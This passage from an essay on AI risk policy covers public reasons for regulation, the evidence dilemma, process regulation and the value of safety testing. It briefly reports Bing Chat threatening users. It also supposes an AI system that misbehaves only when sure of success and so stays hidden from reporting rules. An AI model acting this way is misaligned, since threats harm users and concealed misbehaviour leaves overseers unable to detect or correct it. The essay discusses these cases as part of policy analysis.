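In *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*, Hansson (2011) later made the tests part of a longer procedure. It begins by searching for possibilities that point in different directions and checking them scientifically, which may refute some or make them more specific. Those that survive the two tests deserve more weight if the technology is new, if its effects would have no limit in space or time, or if it would disturb a complex system. The last step is to look for a course of action that people could still defend afterwards, however things turned out. This procedure would remove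 most invented catastrophes before anyone compared them with a threshold, though it doesn't produce a number.

### Reasons that citizens can examine

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to using extinction forecasts concerns government policy. They argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If officials act on a forecaster's probability, they must be able to justify it to the public, and the forecaster has to supply the justification. A cabin owner can buy a bolt on a hunch, but a government that orders every cabin owner to install a steel door has to explain why. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object when companies or other private decision-makers use such forecasts.

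Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The people who would have used those models would bear most of the burden, and the government would be asking them to bear it because of a speculative danger. You could try to include their lost freedom in *H*. But even if the benefits were still greater, Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the government owes these people reasons they can check.

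*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on probabilities too. They say that restrictions would increase the risk without saying by how much, and they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" without specifying the range. On this view, a published number is easier to examine than a word like "negligible", which readers interpret differently.

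The reply gives the Russian invasion of Ukraine as an example. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. In the same weeks, newspapers and politicians variously said that an attack was unlikely, that it was a distinct possibility and that it would not happen. The forecasts were useful, and the example is a good defence of probabilities in general. It is a weak defence of probabilities for human extinction, because the forecasters had new evidence every few days and an answer within three months.

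Narayanan and Kapoor are right that "experts say 3%" is not an adequate public reason. But citizens can examine other things, such as how fast AI systems are improving, how they behave in tests, and what their makers say they are trying to build. None of this is direct evidence of a catastrophe, but people can question it and reject it if it is weak. The demand for public reasons also has a weakness, because reasonable people can reject the belief that advanced AI is safe, and a company that acts on that belief may endanger many people who never consented. Defenders of the demand can answer that it applies to governments, not companies. Estimates of the risk cannot settle whether a government needs a stronger justification for restricting people than for failing to protect them, because that is a moral question.

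Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that would be helpful on balance even if the risk were negligible. A policy whose other benefits outweigh its drawbacks has a probability threshold of zero, so people can support it without agreeing on how likely the risk is. Fixing security holes in important software is a good candidate, since human hackers use them too. However, the commenter who questioned their confidence about restrictions adds that policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A measure that everyone can accept may do far too little if the danger turns out to be real.

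### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments deciding when to act. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and is hard to interpret. Acting too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful rules, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. The report, which has advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, makes no policy recommendations.

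AI is advancing so quickly that waiting for evidence is less useful than it would be for most dangers. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models at the end of a two-year study could do tasks about a hundred times as long as the newest models at its start could. The study's results might be sound but barely apply to the models then in use.

In 2025, several AI developers released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They acted without conclusive evidence that the models would help. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) includes a "proof-seeking fallacy" and a "delay fallacy" among ten errors that are common in public debates about risk.

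Much of the disagreement has been over the phrase "evidence-based policy". Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed an AI safety bill, saying that rules must rest on "empirical evidence and science". In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that governments should make highly committal policy only if the risks behind it meet a high standard of evidence.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that setting the standard too high makes it harder to get the evidence. They argue that the existing evidence is biased in several ways:

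- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why.
- Some harms are much harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily spot openly prejudiced statements by a language model, but subtler prejudice often remains after training has removed these.
- Disasters often follow a long run of success. The space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it in 1986.
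- Technology companies fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI.

The shuttle is a good example of a weak null result. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nine clean flights on their own are compatible with a risk as high as 28% per flight.

Casper and colleagues also describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, wrote, "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". These cases show that companies can abuse a demand for evidence, but not that the demand is usually wrong, because they include only dangers that turned out to be real.

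Casper and colleagues' more useful argument depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which is usually cheaper and produces the missing evidence. They list 15 goals, such as making developers register their most powerful systems, pay for independent risk assessments and report serious incidents.

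Evidence of a danger may never appear unless rules require developers to record it. Lawyers advise companies not to write down possible dangers, because an opponent in court can obtain the documents. An engineer's email to a supervisor about a fault may cause the company to lose a lawsuit. If employees follow this advice, a lack of internal warnings is poor evidence that a product is safe. A lack of warnings would be more informative if developers had to record dangers and let courts and the public see the records.

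Developers may object that reporting rules are a burden, but Casper and colleagues answer that the leading ones have already promised to do much of what the rules would require. They also argue that the rules would lead to stricter laws, as some fear, only if the reports persuaded lawmakers. That is reasonable, but reporting rules can't reveal every danger. If an AI system would misbehave only when it was sure it would succeed, its developer could report honestly for years without having any misbehavior to disclose.

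By July 2025 the two sides had moved closer. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) describes a *Science* paper by 20 scholars, including Bommasani, the first author, and Narayanan. They acknowledged that the tobacco industry had used scientific uncertainty to hold back regulation, and wrote that governments should not remain idle while the evidence is poor, because policy can help gather evidence faster. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make large companies disclose more about safety, track harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Most of these proposals overlap with the 15 goals.

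Researchers still disagree somewhat about whom the rules should cover. The *Science* paper warns against relying entirely on how much computing power a developer uses or how much money it spends on training, since neither reliably indicates danger. Casper and colleagues accept that these measures are crude but defend them for process rules, where a mistake means only that some company does unnecessary paperwork. Their defense seems right, but the warning still seems to apply to bans, where a mistake could keep a harmless product off the market.

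Support for collecting evidence has since become common. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks governments to set up reporting by leading developers so that researchers can better understand the risks. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. It is much harder to agree on which burdensome restrictions, if any, to impose before the evidence is available.

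### What a search is worth

More evidence can cost more than it is worth, but you can work out the value of a search before you make it. In the earlier example, there is a 10% chance of a bear, which would do $10,000 of damage, and a search has a 90% chance of detecting it and gives no false alarms. If the only protection is a $1,000 door that always works, then without a search you lose $1,000 on average whether or not you buy the door.

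With a search, there is a 9% chance that you find signs of the bear and buy the door, which costs $90 on average. There is a 1% chance that the bear is there and you miss it, which costs $100 on average. The total is $190, so you should be willing to pay up to $810 for the search. The same calculation for other prices gives:

| Protection | Threshold | Best choice without a search | Best choice after finding nothing | Most you should pay for the search |
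|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 bolt | 0.1% | Buy | Buy | $0 |
| $500 door | 5% | Buy | Don't buy | $355 |
| $1,000 door | 10% | Either | Don't buy | $810 |
| $5,000 door | 50% | Don't buy | Don't buy | $450 |

A search has value only if its possible results would lead you to do different things. You would buy the bolt whatever you found, so even an excellent search would waste money. You would buy the $5,000 door only if you found a bear. The search is worth most when you start out undecided, because either result would then determine what you do.

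If you would buy the protection without a search but not after a null result, and *d* is the detection probability, the search is worth

*C*(1 − *pd*) − *p*(1 − *d*)*L*

The first part is what you save on average by not buying protection when you find nothing, and the second is your average loss from bears you miss. The search has to be likely enough to detect a bear that finding nothing takes you below the threshold. With the $500 door, if a search had a 50% chance of detecting the bear and found nothing, the probability would still be 5.3%. You would buy the door anyway, so the search would be worth nothing.

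People planning a search usually consider what they would do if it found something, but what they would do if it found nothing is just as important. If an AI developer would release a model with the same safeguards whatever a safety test found, the test is useless for that decision, though researchers may still learn from it. If the developer would keep its safeguards even after the test found nothing, it needs a test that is more likely to detect a problem before it can save anything by removing them.

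Developers can commit to a response before they know a test's result. According to Bengio and colleagues, in 2025 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks that describe the protections they plan to add as their models become more capable. These "if-then" commitments make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. But the companies mostly choose their own thresholds, and outsiders have no established way to check before a release whether the accepted risk is reasonable.

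A search also takes time, and the danger may arrive before it ends, so the expected loss from waiting reduces the search's value. Sometimes a temporary precaution with few drawbacks can reduce that loss. In 1976, for example, the United States could have stored the swine flu vaccine instead of using it at once. If an epidemic had come, some people would have died because of the delay. No epidemic came, so the vaccine could have stayed in storage without harming anyone.
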